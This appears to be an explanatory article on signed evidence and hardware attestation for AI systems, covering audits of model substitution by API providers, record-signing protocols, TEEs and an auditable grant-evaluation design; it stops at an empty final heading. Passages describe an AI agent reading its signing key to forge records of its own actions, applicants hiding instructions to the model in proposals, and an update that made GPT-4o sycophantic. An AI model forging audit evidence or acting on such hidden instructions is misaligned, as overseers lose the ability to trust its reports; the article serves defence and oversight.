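# Assurance levels and signed evidence for AI systems

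## What is a signed assurance certificate for an AI system?

A signed assurance certificate for an AI system is a digital statement that a specific claim about the system is true, such as that a particular model produced an answer or that a particular safety filter was active. The issuer's signature lets anyone check where the statement came from and whether somebody has altered it since. The certificate also gives an assurance level, which rates the strength of the evidence for the claim on an ordered scale. The level does not rate the system itself, so a certificate that only certifies which model is running can have the highest level even if that model behaves badly.

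Most of the techniques behind these certificates come from computer security, where engineers have long needed to know what a remote machine is running. People who pay to use AI models on someone else's servers now need to know this too.

### What an API customer cannot see

A company may pay for a named model through an API, an interface through which its software sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. The provider fills in the model name attached to each reply, so a cheaper model could have written the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a statistical test of whether the customer's replies come from the same distribution as those of the model on the bill. Asking the model for its name is a poor test. A hidden instruction to answer as LLaMA made identification much less accurate, and the models rarely reported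 their own size correctly. Text classifiers did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed copy of itself. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Better statistics help up to a point. *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, then counts the outliers. In tests where a provider swapped one reply in ten, it caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests and under 16 cents in API charges. In one of the other three settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it caught nothing. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), which rules out most closed commercial models. The result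 applies to a batch of replies, so it can't show which model wrote any single one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a check of the model's behavioural fingerprint. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint is only probabilistic evidence of which model is behind an endpoint, and these three services may not be typical of the market, but an accuracy gap that large matters to a customer whatever the cause.

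Even honest providers keep updating what a model name refers to, so the name doesn't identify a fixed system. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a week earlier could not tell whether their results still applied. They also sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the label that OpenAI attaches to each reply to identify the serving configuration. The most stable name, a dated snapshot, returned 37 different labels, and the least stable returned 223. OpenAI has never documented exactly what the label covers, so some of those changes may have been trivial, but customers cannot find out which.

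All this weakens published safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documentation of nine model providers in *Silent Updates*. Seven published quantitative safety results, and none gave outsiders a way to check that the API served the model that was tested. For instance, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version the testers used.

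### Three claims worth certifying

The company might want a certificate for any of three claims: which model and code ran, which rules the provider enforced, and how the system behaves. Each claim needs different evidence.

Identifying a model does not establish which rules it runs under, because a provider can change everything around the weights without changing the weights themselves. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of model outputs, therefore proposes that providers commit separately to the weights, the policy that filters and adjusts the output, the settings for choosing each next word, and the serving code. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running generative models in a hardware-protected sandbox, produces one signed statement for each model call and another for each decision about whether an action is allowed. It also ties the rules to the user's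 original request so that nobody can substitute laxer ones later.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an AI agent attach to each important action a mathematical proof that the action satisfies a formal policy. Gabbay notes that such a proof cannot show that the policy is the right one. For example, a flight-booking agent could provably stay under its spending limit even if someone had mistakenly added a zero to that limit.

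Claims about how a system behaves are the ones most customers care about and the hardest to certify. Providers already publish model cards, which describe a model's training, intended use and test results. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, class a model card as a disclosure and not a verifiable credential, since nothing in it proves that the deployed model is the one it describes. *Attestable Audits* (2025) goes further by running the safety benchmark inside isolated hardware, which ties the score to one exact model and one exact version of the test. But the score only shows how the model performed on that test. The same weights can give different outputs to the same input, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

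A claim about a system's behaviour also depends on a claim about its identity. Ristea and Mavroudis split "this system has property P" into two assertions: that somebody tested some configuration and found P, and that the system a customer reaches today is that configuration. If the second assertion is false, even flawless testing can be useless to the customer.

### The building blocks

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct two files that share one. People can therefore use a hash to identify a file and detect whether it has been replaced. The model host Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed references are practical for hosted models, though a customer still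 relies on Replicate to run the model that the hash identifies. In this field, the hash of the code, configuration or weights that a machine has loaded is called a *measurement*.

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The owner keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The signature establishes origin, as Gabbay stresses, but not truth, because a provider can also sign a false statement.

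A public key is only useful to someone who knows whose it is. A key certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, device or component. The signer's key may need its own certificate, and so on up a chain that ends at a root key the checker already trusts. Web browsers come with a list of these root keys. For a processor, the root key usually belongs to the manufacturer.

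A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor isolated from the machine's operator. In one common kind, the hardware encrypts a whole virtual machine so that the host's operating system cannot read what runs inside. A TEE can also measure what it loaded and report the result, signed with a key that the operator cannot extract.

Remote attestation lets a verifier check what a distant machine is running. The verifier sends a random number, the machine signs that number together with its measurements, and the verifier compares the measurements with the ones it expects. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report.

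An assurance certificate is a signed statement of what somebody has established about a system and how well they have established it. It is easy to confuse with a key certificate, a signed statement of whose key something is, because people call both "certificates". The padlock in a browser relies on a key certificate to show that a visitor is connected to the bank's website, but it doesn't show how the bank handles money. Similarly, a provider with a valid key certificate can sign the output of any model it likes. An assurance certificate relies on key certificates because readers have to know who signed it, but a key certificate alone provides no assurance about what a system runs.

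### Following one piece of evidence

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the vocabulary that much later work borrows. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, published it as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a formal standard. The document defines each role by what that role produces and consumes. The attester produces and signs evidence about its own state. An endorser, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that an approved version should have. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and signs its conclusion, the attestation result. The relying party acts on that result.

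*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) illustrates the roles with a design for a funding agency that uses a model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants outsiders to be able to check the process without seeing the model.

1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of approved hashes (for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model) and places it in a transparency log, an append-only public record that exposes later deletion or rewriting. The agency is the provider of reference values.
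2. When the TEE starts, the processor measures those components and the security settings, and links the hashes into a single measurement. The processor is the attester.
3. The processor signs the measurement together with a random number and a timestamp. This is the evidence. A chain of key certificates connects the signing key to the manufacturer, the endorser.
4. A verifier outside the agency, such as an audit authority, checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published list. If they match, it can issue an attestation result.
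5. An applicant who wants to know whether the announced rubric was really in use could then be the relying party.

A match shows that the machine loaded what the agency had announced. It does not show that the rubric is fair, because an unfair rubric can also match its announced hash. The design allows the manufacturer's own service to act as verifier, and RFC 9334 permits one organisation to hold several roles. But the applicant must then rely on the same company to vouch for the chip and to judge what the chip reports.

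The attestation result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the attester collects the result and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier, which returns the result. Either way, the relying party needs to trust only the verifier's signature and can ignore each chipmaker's formats and root keys. An attestation result that includes a claim and the level of evidence behind it is one form of assurance certificate.

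### Why certificates carry grades

Birkholz and colleagues allow an attestation result to be a plain yes or no. A yes is easy to act on, but it can be based on very different things.

Machines differ in the security evidence they can provide. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes a design, not yet fully built, that gives AI agents their own login keys, and compares the environments where the agents might run. A developer's laptop can usually keep the keys in a security chip but cannot isolate the agent's code from the rest of the machine, whereas a cloud server with a TEE can do both. A single pass mark would either exclude laptops or treat them as equal to these servers. Ganesan therefore translates each vendor's report into one of four levels, so that a service can require a higher level to publish software than to read it. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit,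 Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that builds on RFC 9334, states that relying parties need not treat different types of TEE as equivalent.

Stronger evidence also costs more. A statistical audit costs cents. Serving a model from TEEs at commercial scale takes special hardware, substantial engineering and a key-management system that Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI. In a 2025 comparison by Cai and colleagues, zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about its secret inputs, had even higher overhead for large models. It would be odd to require the same evidence for a tool that summarises newsletters as for one that advises on drug doses.

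A pass mark also discards information the verifier already has. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, the lowest level for a safeguard records only that the safeguard exists, while the highest requires an independent party to have verified measurements of how well it works. A checklist would record both as a pass. Voit and colleagues also distinguish between failures. They sort a verifier's findings into four tiers and separate "none", where the verifier makes no assertion, from "contraindicated", where it finds the attester untrustworthy. A relying party might give a machine rated "none" another chance to produce evidence and cut off one rated "contraindicated".

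The schemes set different requirements for their levels, but in all of them a higher level means more confidence in the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines its levels for audits by people in the same way. For technical evidence, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) explains the order of the levels by who could still falsify the record. Automatic logging prevents the AI agent from doing so. Signatures and outside witnesses prevent the operator and the provider from changing an entry after they have committed to it, and hardware attestation prevents the provider from inventing the entry beforehand. Even the top level is no guarantee, because someone who compromises the root of the attestation can still defeat all of these protections.

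## How does a signature tie evidence to the component that produced it?

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular private key on a particular string of bytes. To tell whether a given component produced the evidence, a verifier also needs to know who could have used the key and exactly what was signed. If every engineer at a company can reach the signing key, a signature identifies the company at best. If two programs can interpret the same bytes differently, the signer may have approved something other than what the verifier sees.

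Specifying which bytes to sign is the easier half of the problem. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) specifies them to the last character for an experimental protocol that records what an AI system decided and did. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, and a policy engine that decides to let the agent pay a €400 invoice has to sign a record of that decision.

### From a record to a signature

AIREP records use JSON, a text format of named fields. JSON does not fix the order of the fields or the spacing, so two programs can write the same record as different bytes and get different hashes. AIREP therefore requires the canonical form from an existing standard (RFC 8785), which fixes the field order, the spacing and the number format.

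Before any of this, the receiving program rejects records in which a field name occurs twice. If a record gave the amount as 400 and then as 4000, some JSON parsers would keep the first value and others the last, so the signer and the verifier could read different amounts. The check has to run on the raw text, because the duplicate can't be detected once a parser has dropped one of the values.

Next the policy engine computes the hash. The hash can't be part of its own input, so the engine leaves out the hash and signature fields, puts the rest of the record into canonical form and adds a line in front. For a decision record in version 0.2 of the protocol, that line is `AIREP/0.2/hash/decision`. The engine then hashes the result with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The added line ties the hash to one protocol, version and record type, so nobody can present a decision record's hash as the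 hash of another type of record. A verifier builds the line from the version and type given in the record, and doesn't try other lines if the hash doesn't match.

Anyone can compute a hash, so somebody who alters the record could simply compute a new one. That is why the engine also signs, using a common signature scheme called Ed25519. It signs three lines of text:

```
AIREP/0.2/sig/decision
ed25519
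sha256:[the hash of the record]
```

The first line prevents anyone from reusing a signature made for another purpose, but only if every other use of the key adds a distinct prefix too. If the engine also used the key to log in to other services by signing whatever random string they send, a malicious service could send the hash of a forged record and attach the resulting signature to the forgery. An AIREP verifier would reject it, because the signature covers the bare hash and not the three lines. But if the service sent all three lines instead, the forgery would pass this check. Keeping a separate key for evidence is safer.

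The verifier recomputes the hash and then checks the signature, taking both the key and the algorithm from its own list of accepted signers. If it took the key from the record instead, an attacker could generate a new key pair, sign a forged record and include the new public key in it. The signature would be valid, so the verifier would accept the record.

Letting a record determine which algorithm is used to verify it is dangerous. Some older libraries for web login tokens read the algorithm from the token itself. Attackers could change a token's label from a public-key signature to HMAC, which relies on a secret shared by both sides, and use the issuer's public key as that secret. The library then ran the HMAC check with the key it had on file, which was the same public key, and accepted the forgery. AIREP records have an algorithm field, but it is only informative, and a wrong value produces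 at most a warning. The first version of the protocol allowed HMAC, but the current one requires Ed25519, a public-key signature scheme. Ed25519 also provides better evidence, because a verifier who shares an HMAC secret could have written the record.

The first version shows why this precision is needed. Emek Can Doğru independently wrote software to produce records in that version and found more than one plausible reading of which bytes to sign. The existing verifiers rejected signatures based on the alternative readings. Version 0.2 specifies the exact bytes, and an independent verifier by Joel Hillier reproduced its six cryptographic test values byte for byte. As of September 2026, nobody had tested an independent producer and an independent verifier of the same version against each other.

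### What the record reports

People who agree on the bytes may still disagree about what the bytes establish. An ordinary log entry such as "payment blocked" could mean that the policy engine decided to block the payment, that a stop instruction went out, or that no money moved. Abak uses four types of record to separate these meanings.

| Record | What it reports | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
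| Decision | A ruling on a request, such as release, block or escalate to a human | The policy engine releases the payment |
| Control | One side sent an instruction, or the other side received it | The payment service receives an instruction to pay €400 |
| Execution | The executor's account of what it attempted: executed, failed or suppressed | The payment service reports that it paid |
| Effect | Somebody's later observation of the result | The company's bank balance is €400 lower |

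No record in the table implies the one below it. The policy engine can release a payment that never reaches the payment service, and a sender's report that it sent an instruction is not evidence that the recipient received it.

The most useful comparison is between what the system authorised and what it did. The control record contains a hash of the authorised action, and the execution record contains a hash of the executed action. If the agent obtains approval for €400 and the payment service then pays €4,000, the hashes differ. Comparing them catches a swap between approval and execution, which a signature on either record alone would miss. Equal hashes show only that the two records agree.

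If the execution record is absent, the software that compares the records marks the evidence as missing. It doesn't count the comparison as passed or the payment as failed, since a lost record and a lost payment look the same from outside. Abak tried the scheme on eleven invented scenarios modelled on the source code of Hermes, an AI agent from Nous Research. They include a mismatch between authorised and executed actions and an instruction that was sent but never executed. These are the developer's own tests on synthetic data, so they show that the format can express these distinctions but not how often real systems would supply all four records.

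### Who could have used the key

This care with bytes doesn't help if the wrong party holds the signing key. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the documentation of a gateway that checks AI agents' tool calls, points out that anyone who holds a signing key kept in ordinary software can construct a valid audit trail after the fact.

AI agents make signing keys harder to protect. An agent reads text from strangers, which may contain hostile instructions, and it can run commands on the machine where it works. If the key is in a file on that machine, the agent may be able to read it, and so may any malicious package it installs. A signature made with that key doesn't show whether the evidence came from the logging component or from the agent itself.

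Ganesan proposes an authenticator that runs as a separate program outside the agent's sandbox and keeps its keys in secure hardware. The design has four kinds of key. A human approver has a passkey, the authenticator has a key for its own identity, and each agent has a different login key for every service it uses. The fourth is an evidence key, which signs only records of actions. Because this key is separate from the login keys, a malicious login request can't produce a signature on a forged record. The authenticator also replaces the evidence key at intervals in a *forward-secure* way, so a thief who obtains today's key can't use it to sign records for earlier periods.

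Every call to an outside service that needs a login has to go through the authenticator for a signature. The authenticator records the call when it signs or refuses, so the record doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did. Actions that need no login, such as editing a local file, don't go through the authenticator. The software that runs the agent can report those actions, but the design labels them as reported by that software, because the software is part of what the evidence is supposed to check.

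Secure hardware stops people from copying a key, but a malicious program on the same laptop could still ask the authenticator to sign something. Ganesan's defence is to have the authenticator sign only for processes it launched. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which process made a request, so this is an ordinary software check that somebody with administrator rights can defeat. Ganesan has not yet tested the check against ordinary malware.

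### Two signatures on one record

Sometimes no single party knows everything a record has to establish. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) covers small programs that plan the steps of an AI workflow. These programs should only be able to request actions, such as web requests or model calls, which a separate component checks and carries out. McCann compiles them to WebAssembly, a bytecode format in which a program must list every outside function it can call. A certifier compares this list with a set of approved functions, then signs a hash of the program together with a hash of the written result of the comparison.

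The certifier examines the program but does not establish whether anyone runs it. The second signature therefore comes from the runtime, the environment that loads the program. This signature covers hashes of the certificate, the certifier's result and an environment description that includes the runtime's version and the certifiers it accepts. A remote verifier looks up the runtime's key in its own trust store, checks both signatures and decides whether the environment is acceptable. If the verifier has a copy of the program, it can also read the list of functions directly instead of relying on the certifier.

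McCann concludes that the verifier needn't individually trust the program's author, the certifier or the execution environment. This seems right for the author but is too strong for the environment. The verifier has to accept the environment's key in advance, and a runtime that skipped the certificate check could sign the same record. McCann's own list of components that must work correctly includes the runtime and the gate that checks certificates.

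The signed fields also include no input, output or random number, so the same record would still verify if somebody attached it to a different result. McCann links certificates to particular results elsewhere, by adding the certificate's hash to a running record of each step. A verifier checking a particular result needs that record as well.

### A TRACE record, field by field

AgenTrust's *TRACE* puts many of these elements into a single format for AI agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. The specification's sample record happens to describe a payment agent too. These are its main fields:

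| Field | Content in the sample |
|---|---|
| `model` | Provider, model name, version and a hash of the weights |
| `runtime` | The type of TEE (AMD's SEV-SNP) and the measurement of what it loaded |
| `policy` | A hash of the rules for the agent, and whether the system enforces them |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash of the log of tool calls, and their number (three) |
| `appraisal` | A verifier's conclusion ("affirming") and a link to the policy it applied |
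| `transparency` | A link to an entry in a public log |
| `cnf` | The confirmation key, a public key for checking the signature |

The fields come from different places, so they don't all deserve the same confidence. The policy hash is among the more trustworthy. The cMCP gateway, TRACE's reference implementation, records measurements of its own code and rules in the hardware's report before it handles any tool call. If someone later swaps in laxer rules, the hash changes. But the hash means little without the enforcement setting, because it is the same whether the gateway enforces its rules or runs in what AgenTrust calls advisory mode, where it logs that a rule forbids a call and then lets the call through.

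The hash of the model's weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model usually runs outside the gateway that the record covers. According to *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), a record currently covers three things at the gateway: which tools the agent called, what the policy decided each time, and which rules were loaded. The sample record names Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model. A company that reaches a closed model through an API has no weights to hash, so it would have to copy the hash from the provider, if the provider published one.

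Anybody can put a new public key into a forged record. AIREP avoids this problem by ignoring keys inside the record. In TRACE, a verifier can rely on the record's confirmation key only if the hardware's report authenticates it or the key is already on the verifier's list. The gateway can also run without a TEE in a software mode for testing, which produces records with valid signatures but no hardware evidence.

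A signature does not by itself check that the signed fields agree with each other. In the sample, the issue time is in June 2025, while the link to the public log is dated June 2026. This is harmless in an illustration, but a signature over the two conflicting dates would still be valid, and only a verifier that compares the fields would detect the conflict.

TRACE builds on the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard format for signed claims about a device or its software. EAT has no fields for AI models, so *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes several, including a model identifier, a hash of the weights and architecture, and a hash of the policy on inputs. The claims can nest, with the hardware measuring the TEE and the TEE measuring the agent's model, so the model hash comes from the layer beneath the agent and not from the agent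 itself. For a closed model behind an API, the draft instead uses an identifier that the verifier can match with a statement from the provider, which is more realistic than the TRACE sample. However, the draft is an individual proposal, and this version expired in August 2026.

Designers also have to decide how much activity one signature should cover. The cMCP gateway signs once per session by default, but operators can set it to sign once per call. Tsyrulnikov (2026) drafted a receipt for a single run of a model, with hashes of the request, the response and the hardware's attestation document. This receipt ties the evidence to one answer, which a customer needs when disputing that answer.

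### Chains, witnesses and logs

A signature protects a record against changes by people who lack the key, but the key's owner can still change the record and sign it again. The signature also doesn't reveal whether another record is missing.

A hash chain makes some deletions and edits detectable. The signed part of each record includes the hash of the previous record, so if someone deletes or edits record 50, the hash in record 51 no longer matches. But removing records from the end breaks no links, so a chain of 100 records with the last 20 removed looks like a valid chain of 80. The key's owner can also change record 50, re-sign it, and then recompute the hashes and signatures in every later record.

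To prevent this, an outside witness can sign the newest hash in the chain, known as the chain head. In AIREP, the witness signs the chain's identity, the head's position and hash, the length of the chain and the time. Once a witness has signed the head at record 100, the operator can't rewrite record 50 without producing a different hash at record 100, and can't pass off 80 records as the full chain. The operator can still change records from 101 onwards until the witness signs again, so if the witness signs once a month, up to a month of records is unprotected.

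The witness must also be a separate party. Abak requires a different identity, a different key and an explicit decision by the verifier to treat the witness as independent, because one company can easily own two keys. Ganesan's design needs almost no extra work to get witnesses. Each signed login that the authenticator sends to a service contains the current chain head, so every service the agent uses receives copies of recent heads. The authenticator also sends out a signed heartbeat, so an administrator who switches it off leaves a detectable gap.

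A dishonest operator might still keep two chains, one for the auditor and one for customers, and a careless or colluding witness might sign both. This is called equivocation. Neither the auditor nor the customers can detect it alone, because each sees only one chain, and all its signatures are valid.

Transparency logs make it harder for a log's operator to hide equivocation, which means showing different versions of the log to different people. A typical log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree by hashing them, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating this until one hash is left that depends on every entry. The operator signs that final hash, the tree head. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is in the tree. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so the operator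 can't delete or rewrite one without being detected. If the operator shows people conflicting trees, they can discover this by comparing tree heads, because no valid proof will connect the two. A draft log for AI agents submitted to the IETF, the body that published the RATS architecture, treats the log's operator as untrusted and relies on independent witnesses to limit equivocation.

Several agent formats are meant to use SCITT, an architecture for logs that accept signed statements and issue receipts for them. Ganesan's authenticator would periodically register its chain heads in such a log. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for whole conversations, including tool calls and reasoning traces, that these logs could accept. In July 2026, Siddique described cMCP's connection to a public log as still in progress.

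Publishing a hash can expose private data, because if there are few plausible inputs, anyone can find the right one by guessing. For example, a competitor who knows the supplier and the format of a payment instruction could hash the instruction with every amount from €1 to €10,000 and see which one matches.

### When the signer lies

Suppose the payment service sends €4,000 to the wrong account, then signs an execution record containing the hash of the authorised €400 payment. The record has the right format, the signature comes from an accepted key, and the recorded action matches the authorised one. The witness still signs the chain head because it receives only a hash, and the transparency log preserves the false report permanently. Abak acknowledges this limit and notes that a signer can also omit an event. AIREP records have a field for what they do and don't cover, but the same signer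 fills it in.

A second source can expose the lie. If the bank signs its own effect record with its own key, the payment service cannot invent the outcome without the bank's help. AIREP's software accepts a claim that the observer is independent only if the observer's authenticated identity, its key and the verifier's policy support that claim. But many events inside an AI system have no outside observer like the bank. Evidence of which weights were loaded, for example, has to come from the machine that ran the model, and that machine's operator may have a reason to lie.

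## How can hardware show which code and model are running?

The operator of a server controls its disks, operating system and network connection, so a signature from ordinary software running on it proves little. A hardware report is stronger evidence because the processor signs it with a key that the operator isn't supposed to be able to extract.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient notes to a language model on a rented cloud server. Before sending anything, it wants evidence that the server is running a software image that the hospital's reviewers have approved. It also wants that image to run in a confidential virtual machine, the kind of TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. With SEV-SNP, AMD's version of this technology, the attestation goes roughly like this:

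1. When the virtual machine starts, a security processor on the chip hashes its initial memory, along with the memory layout and the launch options. This is the measurement.
2. The hospital's verifier generates a random number, or nonce, and sends it to the virtual machine.
3. Software in the virtual machine requests a report and supplies the nonce, which goes into a field reserved for data of the software's choice.
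4. The security processor signs the measurement, the nonce and details such as the firmware version.
5. The verifier checks that a chain of key certificates connects the signature to AMD's root key, that the measurement matches the approved image, and that the nonce is the one it just sent.

Checking the certificate chain detects an invented report that the operator signed with their own key. Comparing the measurements catches a genuine processor running a modified image, and the nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organisation MITRE, also requires that the firmware be recent enough to have no known security holes and that debugging be off.

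The hospital can itself follow the certificates to the chipmaker's root key, or it can accept a signed token from a service, run by the cloud provider or the chipmaker, that has already checked the report. Spina and colleagues don't rank these options, because customers differ in whom they trust. But a hospital that wants protection from its cloud provider gains little if the provider's service checks the report. Early versions of Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a single program, relied on an Intel service to check reports. A later scheme lets anyone check them with certificates from Intel, as Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018) explain in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*.

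### Tying a key to the measured code

So far, nothing connects the report to the machine that will receive the patient notes. A dishonest operator could forward the hospital's nonce to a genuine, approved virtual machine, pass that machine's valid report back to the hospital, and then send the notes to a different machine.

Knauth and colleagues at Intel closed this gap for SGX with a method called RA-TLS. A server using TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, normally presents a key certificate from a certificate authority. In RA-TLS, the program inside the enclave (SGX's protected region) generates a new key pair each time it starts and keeps the private key in protected memory. It puts a hash of the public key into the free field of the hardware report. After the processor's attestation software signs the report, the program embeds the resulting evidence in a certificate that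 it signs itself.

A connecting client checks the evidence and compares the hash in the report with the key in the certificate. The TLS handshake then shows that the server holds the matching private key. If the notes are encrypted for that connection, only the measured program can read them. An application that needs both a nonce and a key in the report can hash them together and put the result in the field.

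The same technique works for signing evidence. If the hash in the report is that of a signing key, a verifier can trace each later signature from the record to the key, then to the measured code, and then to the manufacturer. A hardware report can authenticate the confirmation key in a TRACE record this way. However, the measured code has to guard the key, so before approving the code, reviewers have to check that the operator can't make it sign arbitrary text.

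### What four kinds of hardware measure

| Hardware | What it measures | Whom it shuts out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM, a small security chip | The start-up sequence, from the boot loader to the kernel | Anyone trying to copy the keys it holds | An administrator can still read or change running software |
| Process enclave (Intel SGX) | The initial memory of one protected part of a program | The host's operating system and other programs | The enclave can't measure the rest of the machine |
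| Confidential virtual machine (AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX) | The virtual machine's initial memory and settings | The host's operating system and the hypervisor, which manages virtual machines | Flaws in the software inside the virtual machine |
| GPU in confidential mode (such as Nvidia's H100) | GPU model, firmware and driver versions, and whether confidential mode is on | A host trying to read traffic to the GPU | The report doesn't identify the AI model |

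A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) stores measurements in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. To extend a register, the TPM joins the old value to a new hash, hashes the pair and stores the result. Each stage of start-up hashes the next stage into a register before starting it. The final value depends on every stage and their order, so a malicious program that loads late can't restore the value a clean start would have produced. Some of these registers reset only when the machine loses power.

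An enclave can contain very little code, which makes it easier to review. A confidential virtual machine usually contains a whole operating system, so existing AI software runs in it with few changes, but the verifier has to trust much more code. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that Linux inside such a machine is as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else. If a malicious document exploits a bug in the hospital's approved image, the launch measurement stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the attack.

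Large models run on GPUs, so the hospital needs a GPU report as well as the processor's. The GPU vendor's root key authenticates this second report, but an operator could try to pair a valid processor report with a report from some other GPU. To prevent this, Spina and colleagues derive the GPU's nonce from the same values as the processor's, including the verifier's challenge and the hash of the TLS key. A server with eight GPUs has to produce eight GPU reports, and the whole server fails verification if any of them does.

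### Weights, prompts and tools loaded later

The hospital now has evidence of which software image and GPUs are in use, but perhaps not which model. A launch measurement covers what was in memory at launch, and a server typically reads the model's weights from disk afterwards. The same approved image could load a different model without changing its measurement. The system prompt, the safety filter's settings and the agent's tools can also change after start-up.

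In their draft, Spina and colleagues propose separate evidence for guardrail files, databases and code that is added at runtime. Software in the measured image hashes the files that contain guardrail prompts and filter rules when it loads them. A signed list names the databases that the model may consult, and monitoring software flags connections to any others. Python code that a program downloads or generates while running is harder to cover, because it may never exist as a file that the system hashes, so they rely on monitoring how the program behaves instead.

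Because weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, the draft relies on authenticated encryption instead of hashing them at start-up. Decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. Spina and colleagues consider this equivalent to hashing, but that is true only for tampering by outsiders. Anyone who holds the encryption key can encrypt a different model, which will decrypt successfully. To identify the model, a verifier also needs the file's digest, which the draft recommends recording as evidence.

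Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a system that ties a particular output to a model and an input. A script inside an SGX enclave hashes each file while reading it into protected memory, so the host can't supply one file for hashing and another for use. It then runs the model and produces a signed statement of this form:

```
Sign("IOAtt", hash(model), hash(input), hash(output))
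```

The label at the front gives the type of claim, in this case that the model produced this output from this input. Other enclaves can sign other types, for example that a model with a certain hash reached a certain accuracy on a certain test set. A customer can combine the two statements because both include the model's hash. The verifier also has a list of the claim types allowed for each enclave measurement, so a script approved for measuring accuracy can't be used to certify claims about the training data.

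Requesting a hardware report took 23 to 32 milliseconds in the inference tests. A tiny classifier with 12,290 parameters needed only 0.75 milliseconds for one prediction, including loading and storage, and *Laminator* added almost 30 milliseconds. When Duddu and colleagues attested a signing key once and used it to sign each answer, as in RA-TLS, the added time fell to 0.88 milliseconds.

The largest model tested had only 14.7 million parameters. A language model often takes seconds to reply, so 30 milliseconds would hardly matter. But at the speed in these tests, hashing 100 gigabytes of weights would take nearly three minutes, so a server for large models would have to hash the weights once and keep them in protected memory.

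### A complete example

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a design in which a funding agency publishes the approved hashes. The TEE starts, generates a signing key for the session, and produces a hardware report that certifies the key.

When a proposal arrives, software outside the TEE hashes the original file. It then removes metadata, hidden text and invisible characters, where an applicant might have placed instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned text. It logs both hashes and keeps a list of anything suspicious. Software inside the TEE checks the cleaned text against the logged hash, adds the prompt and the rubric, hashes the complete input, runs the model and hashes its output. It then signs a bundle containing the four hashes, the measurement, the hardware report, the output and a timestamp from an outside authority.

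If an applicant appeals six months later, an auditor can check the report's certificate chain and compare the measurement with the published list, which would expose a switch to a different model or rubric. The output's hash would expose a score changed afterwards, and the hash of the original file would expose a swapped proposal. The auditor didn't send the nonce, so the timestamp has to show when the evaluation took place. A human panel makes the funding decision and records it separately, so the bundle is evidence only of what the model produced.

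The weakest part is the cleaning step, because it happens outside the TEE. The two hashes identify the file before and after cleaning but don't show that the software removed only what it should have. To check that, the auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original and see whether the result matches. Moving this step into the TEE would mean it is measured in the same way as the rest.

Repeated runs are another threat, which the design does not list. A language model can give the same proposal different scores, so the agency could run the evaluation five times and log only the bundle it prefers, which would pass every check. A counter in the signed bundle would reveal extra runs within a session, but restarting the TEE could reset the counter.

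### What attested inference costs

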